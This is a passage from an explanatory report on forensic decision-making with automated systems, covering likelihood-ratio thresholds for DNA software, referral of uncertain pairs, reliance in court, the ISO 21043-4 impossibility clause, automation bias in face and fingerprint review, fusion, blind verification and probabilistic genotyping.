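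German forensic geneticists have published a threshold of this kind in their recommendations for probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates LRs for DNA traces too complex to interpret by hand. Once the LR reaches 30 billion, the expert may state that from an expert's point of view there is "no reasonable doubt" that the characteristics of the trace come from a particular person. Biedermann and Kotsoglou discuss these recommendations in *Scientific imperialism*.

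A likelihood ratio of 30 billion gives posterior odds of about 375:1 if each of 80 million people was equally likely beforehand to be the source. Those odds are high enough for a loss ratio of 100 but not for one of 1,000. A good alibi would lower the odds and other strong evidence would raise them, but the threshold stays the same. Biedermann and Kotsoglou therefore call the threshold "rigid and context-agnostic".

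Under the same recommendations, experts should discard some LRs of up to a million. An LR that large could be decisive for a suspect with prior odds of 1:100, and just as important to a defendant if it pointed to somebody else. In the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, Berger and colleagues criticised the recommendations, arguing that sorting LRs into such categories misrepresents what the software has calculated.

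### Referring uncertain pairs to a practitioner

A system with a single threshold has to decide every pair. A laboratory can instead set two thresholds. The system then reports an association for pairs that score above the upper threshold, reports no association for pairs that score below the lower one, and refers the pairs in between to a practitioner.

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 pairs, 1,000 share a source and 9,000 do not. The system wrongly accepts 0.01% of the different-source pairs, an average of 0.9 pairs. It refers 5% of the different-source pairs (450) and 15% of the same-source pairs (150) to practitioners. If the practitioners reach the wrong conclusion on 5% of referrals, they miss 7.5 true associations and make 22.5 of the batch's 23.4 false ones.

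The practitioners received the 450 pairs that the system could not settle, and the system might have made many more mistakes on those pairs than they did, so this does not mean that they are worse than the system. But the system's 0.01% alone gives a very misleading idea of how often the system and the practitioners together get it wrong.

The human share of the errors depends on how often the system wrongly accepts a different-source pair, how many such pairs it refers, and how often practitioners get those wrong. The mix of pairs in the batch affects the number of errors but not the human share. The 5% error rate for practitioners is the most doubtful figure. In the test of 156 fingerprint examiners described earlier, 0.2% of responses to different-source pairs were false identifications. At that rate, human review would add only 0.9 false associations, the same number as the system. In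 *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) cite a recent proficiency test in firearm identification with a false-positive rate of nearly 20%, which would produce 90. They warn that the value of such tests depends on their design and scoring, so a laboratory should not use either figure as its own. It needs results from its own practitioners on the kind of pairs its system refers, which are likely to be harder than average.

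A laboratory can also use the decision rule to check whether referral is worthwhile. At a loss ratio of 100, the practitioners' 22.5 false associations weigh as much as 2,250 missed ones. If the laboratory had reported all 600 referred pairs as inconclusive, it would have missed 150 true associations and made no false ones in the band, a better result by its own loss ratio than the review produced. For the review to be worthwhile, practitioners would need an error rate below about 0.33% on both kinds of pair, even before counting their time. They could do better if they could call difficult pairs inconclusive themselves, an option this example leaves out.

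### When there is no time for review

A referral band works only if someone has time to review the referrals. In *Use of Automated Systems for Rapid Decisions*, Spichiger and Bollé consider an airport where security staff want to identify dangerous passengers before they board. A system extracts data from a suspect's phone, analyses it automatically and indicates whether it found suspicious material. No expert in digital traces can check the result before the flight leaves, so the officer at the airport has to decide whether to hold the passenger.

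The prior odds that a passenger is dangerous are very low, and they vary with the person and the flight's origin and destination. Suppose that one passenger in a million is dangerous, and that the system flags 99% of dangerous passengers and 0.1% of the rest. Among ten million passengers, it would flag about ten dangerous passengers and 10,000 others. The LR for a flag is 990, but the posterior odds that a flagged passenger is dangerous are only about 1:1,000.

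Whether that is enough depends on what the officer does next. If letting an attacker board is 10,000 times worse than delaying a harmless passenger for twenty minutes, the loss ratio is 1:10,000 and the officer should ask some questions. An arrest does far more harm to an innocent person and would need much higher odds, so one threshold in the software cannot suit both actions.

Spichiger and Bollé set legal and ethical considerations aside to concentrate on how the system works, but those considerations are part of the calculation. The loss ratio should include the harm to the 10,000 harmless passengers, and basing the prior on the person risks singling people out for where they come from. Examining every passenger would also mean searching ten million phones, and no threshold can make up for that.

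Spichiger and Bollé's scenario includes no measurements, but it shows why testing the software alone would be insufficient. Besides the system's performance, they list how well the officer understands the system, the context of the traces, the risk the officer perceives, and organisational and personal factors, all of which can change over time. After an attack elsewhere, for example, officers might start holding people on weaker results even though nobody had changed the software.

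### Relying on a result in court

A judge or juror who hears a system's result in court must also decide whether to rely on it. Biedermann and Lau define reliance as taking an expert's or machine's output into account. They treat it as a decision for each fact-finder, separate from the court's earlier decision to admit the evidence and from the eventual verdict. A juror could rely on a report that links the defendant to a mark on a weapon and still acquit.

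The fact-finder can err by relying on an incriminating report when it is wrong or by disregarding it when it is right. Biedermann and Lau apply the rule derived above to the losses from these two errors. In their example, an examiner would report support for H1 with a probability of 0.9 if the defendant left the mark and 0.2 if somebody else did, so the report has an LR of 4.5. Starting from even odds, the fact-finder would then put the probability that the defendant left the mark at about 82%. With a loss ratio of 10 they would need 91%, so the better choice is not to rely on the report.

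The LR in this calculation compares how probable the report itself is under each proposition, including the possibility of a mistake, so it is not the LR that the expert or software prints. If the laboratory would wrongly report support once in 10,000 times when somebody else left the mark, a fact-finder should not give the report an LR above 10,000, even if the printed figure is 1,000,000. In the earlier example with prior odds of 1:100, this lowers the posterior odds from 10,000:1 to at most 100:1, where deciding to associate the mark with the suspect is no longer clearly better than deciding not to, but at best equally good.

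Validation studies and proficiency tests can help fact-finders estimate these probabilities, but Biedermann and Lau regard them only as a starting point. An average error rate covers marks that may have been much clearer or much worse than the one in court. It also doesn't reflect the other evidence or how bad each mistake would be for the people it affects, who are often not the people who decide to rely on the result.

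People who would prefer to keep probabilities out of the decision could follow the minimax rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Biedermann and Lau show that if wrongly incriminating someone is the worst outcome, a fact-finder following this rule would never rely on an incriminating report, however strong, and would always rely on one that pointed away from the defendant, however weak. A court that uses any incriminating evidence therefore has to accept some chance of wrongly incriminating someone.

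Biedermann and Lau's model also has a strange consequence. A fact-finder may "rely" on a report with an LR of 1, which adds nothing, if the other evidence has already made H1 probable enough. They explain that reliance then means acknowledging the direction in which the report points. But this suggests that the model tests whether the fact-finder is sure enough of H1 rather than whether the report is useful. A juror who multiplies the prior odds by 4.5 has already given the report its proper weight, and it is not obvious why they should disregard it because the resulting probability falls short of 91%. The rule makes more sense for an action, such as an arrest or a declared association, than for taking evidence into account.

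### Who may decide the source

An expert who declares that a trace comes from a particular person has made a decision that requires prior odds and losses. Biedermann and Kotsoglou argue that neither is within the expert's domain. The prior odds depend on the rest of the case, much of which the expert has not seen and should not assess. The losses depend on value judgments, which a qualification in genetics gives the expert no special authority to make. They conclude that the expert should report how strongly the findings support each proposition and let the court decide the source of the trace.

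The German geneticists Hahn and colleagues reply that courts want more than an LR. In their experience, a judge who hears one always asks what it means in the expert's opinion, and the court remains free to reject the answer. Biedermann and Kotsoglou find this unconvincing. They argue that German law gives the assessment of evidence to the fact-finder, whatever individual judges may ask for, and that a defendant will struggle to challenge an expert who has just declared that there is no reasonable doubt.

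Hahn and colleagues have a point about the judge's difficulty, since few people know what to do with a figure of 30 billion. An expert could help by showing the court what posterior odds follow from a range of prior odds and letting it choose among them, so that the expert doesn't decide the source.

Replacing the expert with a machine does not solve the problem. Biedermann and Lau accept that automatic systems already make decisions in one-to-one biometric checks, which compare a person with a single stored record. These systems usually work with good images, and their designers and owners have judged the errors tolerable. Searching a poor-quality crime scene mark against many people involves much higher stakes. To delegate the decision in such a search properly, someone would have to program in the uncertainties and values of the individual case, or everyone would have to accept a rough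 substitute for them.

Researchers disagree about how far this criticism applies to current research. After Biedermann criticised claims of source "identification" in the forensic literature, Morrison, Ramos and colleagues (2022) accused him of attacking a strawman in the title of their reply, *A strawman with machine learning for a brain*. Morrison does agree with Biedermann that categorical conclusions are logically flawed.

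The objection is strongest in court, where the law gives the decision to someone else. It is weaker for a ten-finger search that updates a police record automatically, or for a decision about whom to investigate, because no fact-finder is involved at that stage. The organisation that runs the system has to set the threshold. It could at least publish the prior odds and loss ratio it used, so that others could object to them.

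### The dispute over "impossible" in ISO 21043-4

ISO 21043-4 (2025), the part of an international forensic standard that covers interpretation, lets experts decide the source in some cases. Examiners are to assess likelihood ratios, but they may also give a categorical opinion when they judge that "it would be impossible to obtain the observations if any alternative proposition were true".

This clause is logically sound. If the findings are impossible under every alternative, the denominator of the LR is zero and the LR is infinite. Any prior odds above zero then lead to certainty, whatever the loss ratio, so an examiner who could establish impossibility would not need to know anything about the rest of the case.

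In *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'* (2026), Kotsoglou and Biedermann argued that examiners can almost never justify a claim that another source is impossible. In their example, a firearms examiner compares a bullet from a crime scene with test shots from a seized gun, finds that the marks correspond, and declares it impossible that another gun fired the bullet. Kotsoglou and Biedermann distinguish the alternatives an examiner actively considers from those the examiner dismisses without examination. Here the examiner tested only one gun, so nearly every gun in the world falls into the second group. The standard gives no rule for how many alternatives an examiner must consider. An exception would be a case in which only a few known guns could have fired the bullet and the examiner tested them all, but even then the examiner would have to assume that the observations contained no error.

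A more favourable reading is that the clause is so strict that it should prevent nearly all categorical conclusions. The example in the standard's annex gives this reading some support because it concerns excluding one source, which is often far easier than excluding every source but one. Kotsoglou and Biedermann acknowledge this reading but call it idealistic. They cite Morrison and colleagues, who pointed out that whether the requirement is met depends on human judgement, which makes it vulnerable to bias. An examiner who has always felt certain about identifications can keep making them and still comply with the wording.

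The standard also forbids examiners from presenting categorical opinions as fact. Kotsoglou and Biedermann see a contradiction in letting an examiner rule out every alternative and then deny making a factual claim. Doing both is not strictly contradictory, since an examiner can hold a firm opinion and label it as an opinion, but the label may make little difference to a juror who has just heard the word "impossible".

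For fingerprints, the test results count against using the word literally. Examiners in the 156-person study sometimes identified a mark with the wrong person's print, so a correspondence that convinces an examiner can occur when somebody else left the mark. Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that if an examiner means only that such a coincidence is extremely unlikely, the claim is about probability and should be expressed as a likelihood ratio. A court can then combine it with the other evidence, which it cannot do with a claim of impossibility.

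## When a system recommends and a practitioner decides

Laboratories and police forces keep a person in the loop mainly to catch the software's mistakes, but a reviewer who can change wrong outputs can also change right ones. In experiments with faces, people often did both, and when the system was accurate, they changed more right outputs than wrong ones.

### What the practitioner sees

Face recognition software converts each image into a string of numbers, typically 128 to 512, and calculates how similar two strings are. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) describes two uses of the result. At an airport passport gate, the software compares the traveller with one stored photograph and proposes an answer, "same" or "different". Officers monitor the gates for errors and deal with anyone the gates reject.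 In a search, the software takes an image, called the probe, and returns a list of candidates, as an AFIS does.

Each kind of output can sway a practitioner differently. When the system proposes an answer, they may agree with it before examining the evidence properly. A ranking suggests which candidates are most likely to be the true source, so they may study the first candidate more closely than the tenth. A score of 98 beside a face may make that face look more like the probe image. Many face recognition systems also display personal details, such as a candidate's criminal record (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*). Psychologists call relying on those details contextual bias rather than automation bias, because the information is unrelated to the software's comparison.

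A practitioner can reasonably give some weight to a ranking or score, because the first candidate is usually more likely than the tenth to be the true source. Harm arises when the practitioner follows a wrong output or overrules a correct one.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a system answers "same" or "different" and is right with probability a. Reviewers correct a share o of its errors and overrule a share w of its correct answers. The accuracy of system and reviewers together is then

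a(1 − w) + (1 − a)o

This is higher than a, the accuracy of the system alone, only if

(1 − a)o > aw

Review improves accuracy only if reviewers remove more errors than they add. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and reviewers correct 40% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors and the reviewers fix 20 of them. The combined accuracy is then higher than the system's own only if the reviewers wrongly overrule fewer than 20 of the 950 correct answers, or about 2.1%. If they overrule 7% of the correct answers, they add about 66 errors, and the combined accuracy falls to about 90%.

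The more accurate the system, the lower w must be. With the same o, w must stay below 0.4% when a = 0.99, but can be as high as 17% when a = 0.70. This favours sending reviewers only the outputs the system is unsure about, as a referral band does, but people may also correct the fewest errors in those cases. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, warns that having a person confirm each result is not a sufficient safeguard, because face recognition errors tend to occur in difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct them.

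The condition weights all errors equally, but a laboratory may not. Suppose that 95% of the associations a system proposes are correct, that reviewers can only accept or reject them, and that the laboratory considers a false association ten times worse than a missed one. Rejecting a false association then does ten times as much good as rejecting a true one does harm, so reviewers can reject up to 21% of the true associations before review does more harm than good. Reviewers who reject 7% of the true associations still make the results less accurate overall, but they do more good than harm by the laboratory's weighting.

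The condition also compares review with the system alone. A laboratory that would never let the system report by itself will care more about whether its practitioners do better with the system than without it. The two comparisons gave different results in the experiments.

### Matching faces with a computer's advice

Carragher and Hancock registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance and ran five experiments. The participants were untrained adults in the UK, recruited online and paid £2.50. Each judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84, half of them showing the same person and half different people. In the second set, some participants saw "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different", while control groups saw that the computer was offline.

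The advice came from a simulated system because the real neural network it was based on had classified all 168 pairs correctly. To create errors, the researchers usually reversed the network's answer on the pairs closest to its threshold, where a real system would be most likely to fail. In the last experiment, they chose the errors based on how easy or hard people had found the pairs.

| Experiment and advice | System alone | People before advice | People with advice |
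|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Answer only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 1b. Answer and similarity value | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 2a. Accurate system, accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 2a. Poor system, accuracy disclosed | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 2b. Accurate system, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 2b. Poor system, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 3. System wrong on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
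| 3. System wrong on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every accurate system improved people's accuracy, but no group did as well as its accurate system did alone. In the first experiment, the system was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, and participants knew that it would be right 97.6% of the time. They were right 83.5% of the time, so they must have overruled between 14% and 17% of its correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they corrected. To match the system's accuracy, even reviewers who corrected both errors could have overruled at most 2.4% of its correct answers.

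Neither showing participants a similarity value beside each answer nor telling them the system's accuracy in advance made a significant difference, although the similarity value indicated when the system was least certain. The poor system didn't worsen people's performance, even when the researchers had said only that it would be right on "most" trials. Participants therefore seem to have had some idea of how reliable the system was in general, but little idea of whether any particular answer was right.

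In the last experiment, one system was wrong only on pairs that people found very easy. At least 89% answered them correctly without advice. The researchers predicted that participants would spot these mistakes, accept the system's other answers and beat its score. But the group using it scored 82.9%, compared with 90.5% for the system alone, and participants did worse on the easy pairs when the system gave the wrong answer. If they still corrected 80% of its errors, they must have overruled about 17% of its correct answers, twice what the break-even condition allows.

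These were members of the public with little at stake, and unlike forensic examiners, they could not answer "inconclusive". Two earlier studies found that people leaned towards a computer's answer, whether it was right or wrong, but the systems in those studies were fictitious and unusually inaccurate. In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), the labels were right on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest. Neither study tested the same people without labels, so neither could show whether the advice made them more or less accurate overall.

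### Rank and the fingerprint examiner

The best evidence from working practitioners comes from Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. They put test material into the normal work of 23 qualified fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were in a study. In the first experiment, each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates, and had to reach a conclusion on every candidate. Most lists did not contain the matching print. In the others, the researchers put it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons in all.

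Moving the matching print up or down the list had no significant overall effect on how often examiners missed it. They wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive in 26% of cases when it was at the top, 26% when it was at the bottom and about 30% in between. However, they spent longest on it when it came first, and they missed it more often when they compared quickly, particularly when it was lower down the list. This suggests that rank affects how much attention a print gets, though examiners may also have been quick for other reasons, and the study could not separate these explanations.

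Examiners made only 49 false identifications, or 0.09% of comparisons. The number falls to 12 without the lists on which an examiner identified more than one print, since most of those were probably misclicks. In both counts, the errors clustered around the first two positions on the list. Some occurred even when the true match was further down the same list.

Rank may not fully explain these errors. An AFIS puts the most similar prints first, so the wrong prints at the top were probably also the closest lookalikes. Dror and Wertheim reply that if similarity were the cause, false identifications would appear only in lists without the true match. That doesn't follow, because an examiner who overlooks the true match, as these examiners did more than a quarter of the time, can still mistake the closest lookalike for a match.

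Their second experiment deals with the problem better because the researchers rearranged some of the lists at random, so that a print's position in those lists no longer reflected its similarity to the mark. False identifications were again more common near the top. The analysis pooled rearranged lists with ordinary ones and covered only 31 errors, so it supports an effect of rank but does not establish its size.

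The researchers also widened the range of scores on some lists, so that some candidates looked much stronger than others. This had no significant overall effect on missed matches in the second or third experiment. Examiners were apparently less sensitive to the scores than to the order of the candidates, although the third experiment, which altered both, found interactions that are hard to interpret.

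### Scores and criminal records beside a face

Stewart and Kukucka tested the effects of scores and personal details separately, using 149 untrained American adults. Each participant compared two probes from real criminal investigations with three candidates apiece. None of the candidates was thought to be the person in the probe, so anyone who picked one was presumably identifying the wrong man.

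For one probe, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the face scored 98 as more similar to the probe (4.21 on average) than the faces scored 90 (3.58) or 84 (3.20). But the scores did not affect whom they picked. Of the 110 people who chose someone, almost exactly a third chose each candidate. One reason could be that 84 is still a high score, so all three candidates may have looked like strong matches.

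For the other probe, the researchers chose at random which candidate to describe as having committed similar crimes, which as having been in prison at the time and which as having served in the Coast Guard. This time the details did affect the choice. Among the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, 26% the man in prison and 23% the former coastguard. The man in prison could not have committed the crime, so some participants must have missed or misread that detail.

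This does not prove that a criminal record sways people more than a score. The score task used only white faces and the other task used only black faces. Most participants were white, and people generally find faces of another race harder to match. A reviewer of Stewart and Kukucka's paper also pointed out that participants could not learn how far to trust the software from a single trial of each kind. Only 21 participants passed the planned attention check, so the researchers kept everyone in the analysis. Inattention would probably weaken the effects rather than create them, but it means these participants represent careful examiners poorly.

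Experiments that assign advice at random show that advice influences people, but following random advice can never improve accuracy, whereas following a real score often will. Carragher and Hancock's experiments are more useful for judging the overall effect of advice on accuracy, because their better systems gave advice that was accurate enough to be worth following.

### Who does the reviewing

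Regular use of face recognition software does not seem to make people good at reviewing the candidates it selects. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian passport staff on lists of eight faces that commercial software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. Half the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find it or say it wasn't there.

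The 24 review staff, who check such lists in their daily work, were right on 48.1% of lists, and 48 untrained students and members of the public were right on 47.6%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but missed every fraud. Seven specialist facial examiners, who had more training and regularly made detailed comparisons, scored 69.1%. They picked the wrong face far less often than the other groups, but were just as likely to say the applicant was absent when the applicant was on the list.

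The researchers shuffled the faces and displayed no scores, so deference to rank did not cause these errors. The task is hard, and the software makes it harder by searching a huge database for lookalikes. Real checks may be harder still, because fraudulent applications are rare (about 1 in 400, by one estimate) and people are more likely to overlook things they seldom see.

The specialists' result is encouraging, but there were only seven of them, and the study can't show whether they did better because of training or natural ability. Years in the job did not predict accuracy, and individual scores among passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had already found large differences between officers in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*. Officers wrongly accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs when comparing them with the person in front of them, but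 some were very accurate.

An organisation could therefore gain a lot by testing people before giving them the job. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes such a test, built from the same kind of passport candidate lists. Selection might not fix everything, because in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people who were better at matching faces on their own did not gain significantly more or less from the computer's advice.

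Many police users of face recognition have been neither selected nor trained for it. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training. Across seven government agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### Arrests after facial recognition searches

In an investigation, a reviewer's mistake can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, and Stewart and Kukucka list wrongful arrests among the known harms of face recognition. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) objects to treating the technology as a single point of failure. An investigation involves a series of judgements by software and people, and police are supposed to use the search only to support their ordinary inquiries. This is a fair correction to headlines that blame the algorithm alone. It also means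 that when police arrest the wrong person after a search, the reviewer and every later check have failed.

The later checks can fail together because they are not independent of the search. Schecker (2026) describes a case in which a probe image was mistakenly matched to a man named Beau Burgess, and the evidence included an eyewitness identification from a pack of photographs. Schecker argues that leads from face recognition make witnesses more likely to identify the wrong person. The software searches for somebody who looks like the culprit, so if it finds the wrong person, the same resemblance may mislead the witness.

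Suppose, for illustration, that a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time and an unrelated innocent suspect 5% of the time. The pick then has a likelihood ratio of 12. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 30% of the time, the ratio falls to 2. A detective who treats the pick as strong, separate confirmation is counting much of the same resemblance twice.

SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, said in its 2022 position on facial recognition that a candidate returned by the system is only a lead. It said trained staff should review the candidate, and police should investigate further and consider the results before making an arrest. This is sensible advice, but police could formally meet it with an identification from a witness who picked the candidate only because he resembles the culprit.

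Officers in the street have less time to check a match. According to Computer Weekly, Fussey and Murray found that officers in live face recognition trials tended to stop the people the system flagged, even when the match was wrong. The researchers called this a "presumption to intervene". This is evidence of automation bias outside the laboratory, though an officer might reasonably stop someone to check the match.

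Known cases can show how wrongful arrests happen, but not how often. Ten wrongful arrests would be one in a thousand if 10,000 arrests had followed a search, and one in ten if only 100 had. In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee in 2021 (*Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*), White, Towler and colleagues wrote that some US police forces kept no records of their searches and that nobody knew how accurate the software and its users were together in realistic conditions. The count of wrongful arrests is also incomplete, because some innocent people never prove the mistake, and in some cases it never emerges that police ran a search.

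Even with good records, the choice of denominator can greatly change the reported error rate. In the London trials mentioned earlier, the Metropolitan Police reported a false-positive rate of 0.1% by dividing the false alerts by everyone who had walked past the cameras. This measures how likely the system is to flag a passer-by by mistake. Independent researchers from the University of Essex divided the false alerts by the number of people the system had flagged, which measures how often an alert is wrong, and got about 80%. Neither rate measures how many errors the officers caught. To measure that, police would have to record what the system proposed, what the reviewer decided and who the person turned out to be.

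A list of wrongful arrests cannot show whether face recognition makes policing more or less accurate, because witnesses also identify the wrong person when police use no software. A fair comparison would need similar cases in which police did not run a search.

### Hiding, delaying and shuffling the output

The simplest protection is for practitioners to reach a view before they see the system's answer, which separates Level 2 from Level 3 on the six-level scale. This is easy to arrange when the system compares one pair. In a database search, the practitioner has no candidate to judge until the system supplies one, but they can still assess the trace first and record the features they intend to rely on. Judging the trace alone prevents a candidate print from influencing that assessment. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent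 Fingerprint Suitability* that examiners were more willing to call a mark suitable for comparison when a non-matching print lay beside it than when they saw the mark alone.

Stewart and Kukucka would let practitioners see the score after recording a decision, and then change the decision if they documented the change. They acknowledge that this might not prevent bias. It would at least give the laboratory a record of how often practitioners changed their decisions after seeing the score. If the laboratory used samples of known origin, it could also work out o and w.

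A more cautious version hides the scores permanently. In the experiments above, this would have made little difference, since the similarity values did not help Carragher and Hancock's participants and scores did not change whom Stewart and Kukucka's participants picked. The evidence for hiding criminal records is stronger, because a record is irrelevant to whether two faces match but clearly affected the choices in Stewart and Kukucka's study. If the record matters to the case, the detective can weigh it separately.

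Shuffling the candidates is harder to assess. Stewart and Kukucka recommend it as part of their most cautious approach, and Gibb and Riemen have proposed it for fingerprints, on the grounds that examiners cannot favour the top of a list that has no order. But in Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, examiners missed more matching prints on the rearranged lists, with the odds of a miss rising by almost half. In the third experiment, rearranging had no significant overall effect.

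Those examiners believed they were looking at a normal ranking, with scores that fit the order, so they had reason to hurry through the lower prints. An examiner who knew the order was random might spread their attention more evenly. They would also lose the useful information in the ranking, and on a list of 100 faces they could spend hours on candidates whose low rank was justified. A laboratory could shuffle only the top ten, but it should measure missed associations as well as false ones before adopting the practice.

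Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as lookalikes who had died before the crime. At present, a reviewer who picks the wrong candidate may never find out. Picking one of these known innocents would be an obvious error, and over many searches such errors would let the organisation estimate how readily its staff accuse the wrong person. Their experiment did not test this or any of their other proposals.

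### Combining the two judgements by formula

In fusion, the practitioner and the system judge the same pair separately, and a formula combines their ratings, usually as a weighted average, so the practitioner does not weigh the system's answer. CSAFE reports that a NIST-led study of trained forensic face examiners and algorithms achieved the highest accuracy by combining the two. Carragher and Hancock cite this study, by Phillips and colleagues (2018), as evidence that fusion can be more accurate than either source alone. Carragher and Hancock's own participants, who saw the computer's answer first and weighed it themselves, never outperformed an accurate system.

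One group's training is only one possible reason for the difference. Fusion also keeps the human judgement free of the system's influence and applies the same weights every time. No experiment described here tested the same examiners under both arrangements, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

Fusing two sources works only if their ratings express degrees of confidence. Suppose an examiner is right on 90% of pairs and a system on 95%, for both kinds of pair, and that their errors are independent. An answer of "different" from the examiner has an LR of 1/9, and an answer of "same" from the system has an LR of 19. Their product is about 2, which still favours "same". With plain answers and even prior odds, the formula always favours the more accurate source's answer, and the other source never changes which answer that is.

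Graded ratings can change the result. If the system's score is barely above its threshold, with a likelihood ratio (LR) of 2, but the examiner sees a clear difference, with an LR of 1/50, the product is 1/25 and the examiner's judgement prevails. The formula lets a confident examiner overrule a weak result from the system, which reviewers are supposed to do but often don't.

The multiplication overstates the evidence if the two sources tend to fail on the same pairs. Carragher and Hancock found that pairs of the same person that the software scored as less similar were also harder for people (a correlation of 0.56). The overlap was smaller but still present for pairs of different people. A laboratory would have to estimate the overlap from test data and adjust the formula.

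Fusion also takes the decision away from the practitioner, who contributes a rating but can no longer accept or reject the result. By the usual definition, there is then no human in the loop. Carragher and Hancock would still let operators flag egregious errors. That seems prudent, since software sometimes makes mistakes that are obvious to a person, but every veto again risks overruling a correct answer. The laboratory would need to limit vetoes to stated grounds, such as a probe that shows the wrong person in the frame, and count how often they are right.

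### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

Stewart and Kukucka want a qualified colleague to verify each judgement without knowing what the first person decided. This only works if the colleague can't guess the decision. If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner knows the first examiner's conclusion as soon as the file arrives, so the laboratory has to include exclusions and inconclusive results too. It should also withhold the system's rank and score from the second examiner, or both examiners may make the same mistake because they followed the same output.

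Blind review prevents fewer errors than you would calculate by multiplying the examiners' error rates, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose each examiner makes a false association on 2% of different-source pairs. If the errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, both examiners will be wrong on 0.04% of pairs. If all the errors fall on the hardest tenth of pairs, where each examiner is wrong 20% of the time, both will be wrong on 0.4%, ten times as many. A database search will produce more of these hard pairs than a comparison with a suspect whom police found by other means, because it is designed to find the closest lookalikes.

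Even so, in this example a second reviewer removes four out of five false associations if the laboratory reports an association only when both examiners agree. This rule also leads to more missed associations, because either examiner can now prevent a true one from being reported. If each independently misses 10% of true associations, the pair misses 19%. A laboratory that considers false associations much worse than missed ones may accept this. For a search that only produces leads, it might prefer to keep a candidate whom only one examiner supports, tell the detective about the disagreement, and require stronger evidence from elsewhere before anyone makes an arrest.

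## When a system produces the result with little or no human judgement

Fingerprint examiners who use FRStat or a candidate list still compare the prints themselves. When a DNA sample comes from several people, the comparison is often too complex to do by eye, so an analyst sets up a calculation, checks that it ran properly and reports the output. This is roughly Level 4 on the six-level scale. Other systems finish ordinary cases without human review. People see only the cases that the system sets aside, so a mistake in any other case can go unnoticed.

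### How probabilistic genotyping weighs a mixed DNA profile

A laboratory produces a DNA profile by copying short stretches of DNA from about 20 places, called loci, where a sequence repeats more times in some people than in others. Each version is called an allele and is named for its number of repeats. Everyone has two alleles at a locus, one from each parent, though the two may be identical. An instrument displays the alleles as peaks, so one person produces one or two peaks at a locus, and two people can produce up to four.

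Crime scene samples are rarely this clear. *Algorithms on Trial* (Sallavaci, 2025) describes the main complications. An allele may not appear because there was too little DNA or it had degraded (drop-out). Small amounts of stray DNA may add an allele that doesn't belong (drop-in). The copying process also creates small false peaks, typically one repeat shorter than the real allele (stutter). Peak heights help to show which alleles belong together, because a person who left more DNA generally produces higher peaks (Netherlands Forensic Institute, *New milestone for comparisons with DNA database*, 2024).

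Probabilistic genotyping software uses a statistical model of these effects to calculate an LR. Suppose a swab from the kitchen window contains DNA from two people, one of whom left far more than the other. One locus has tall peaks for alleles 12 and 15 and a short one for 18. The main contributor must have 12 and 15. The minor contributor must have 18, but their second allele could be a 12 or 15 hidden beneath a tall peak, or another 18.

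The program calculates how well each possibility explains the peak heights. It tries many values for unmeasured quantities, such as how much DNA each person left, and compares the heights predicted from these values with the measured heights. It also needs data on how common each genotype (pair of alleles) is. The figures below are invented.

| Minor contributor's genotype | How well it explains the heights | Share of people who have it | Product |
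|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 18 | 0.6 | 2% | 0.012 |
| 12 and 18 | 0.3 | 1% | 0.003 |
| 18 and 18 | 0.1 | 0.25% | 0.00025 |

Let H1 be that the suspect, who has alleles 15 and 18, is the minor contributor, and H2 that an unknown, unrelated person is. If H1 is true, only the suspect's genotype matters, which has a value of 0.6. If H2 is true, the minor contributor could have any of the three genotypes, so the program adds up the products and gets 0.01525. The LR is 0.6 / 0.01525, or about 39. The main contributor's genotype affects both halves of the ratio equally, so it cancels out.

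A suspect with 12 and 18 would get an LR of about 20, because his genotype fits the heights less well. A method that did not use the heights would give both men an LR of 31.

The program then multiplies the LRs for the different loci, so the totals grow large. Ten loci with an LR of 39 each would give a combined LR of about 8 million billion. Real programs also allow for drop-out, drop-in, stutter and shared ancestry. Sallavaci puts the number of calculations in the hundreds of thousands, so an analyst can't check the answer by hand.

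### What the analyst still decides

In Sallavaci's account, the analyst selects the number of contributors and the user defines the two propositions. Both choices come before the calculation and can change the likelihood ratio a great deal.

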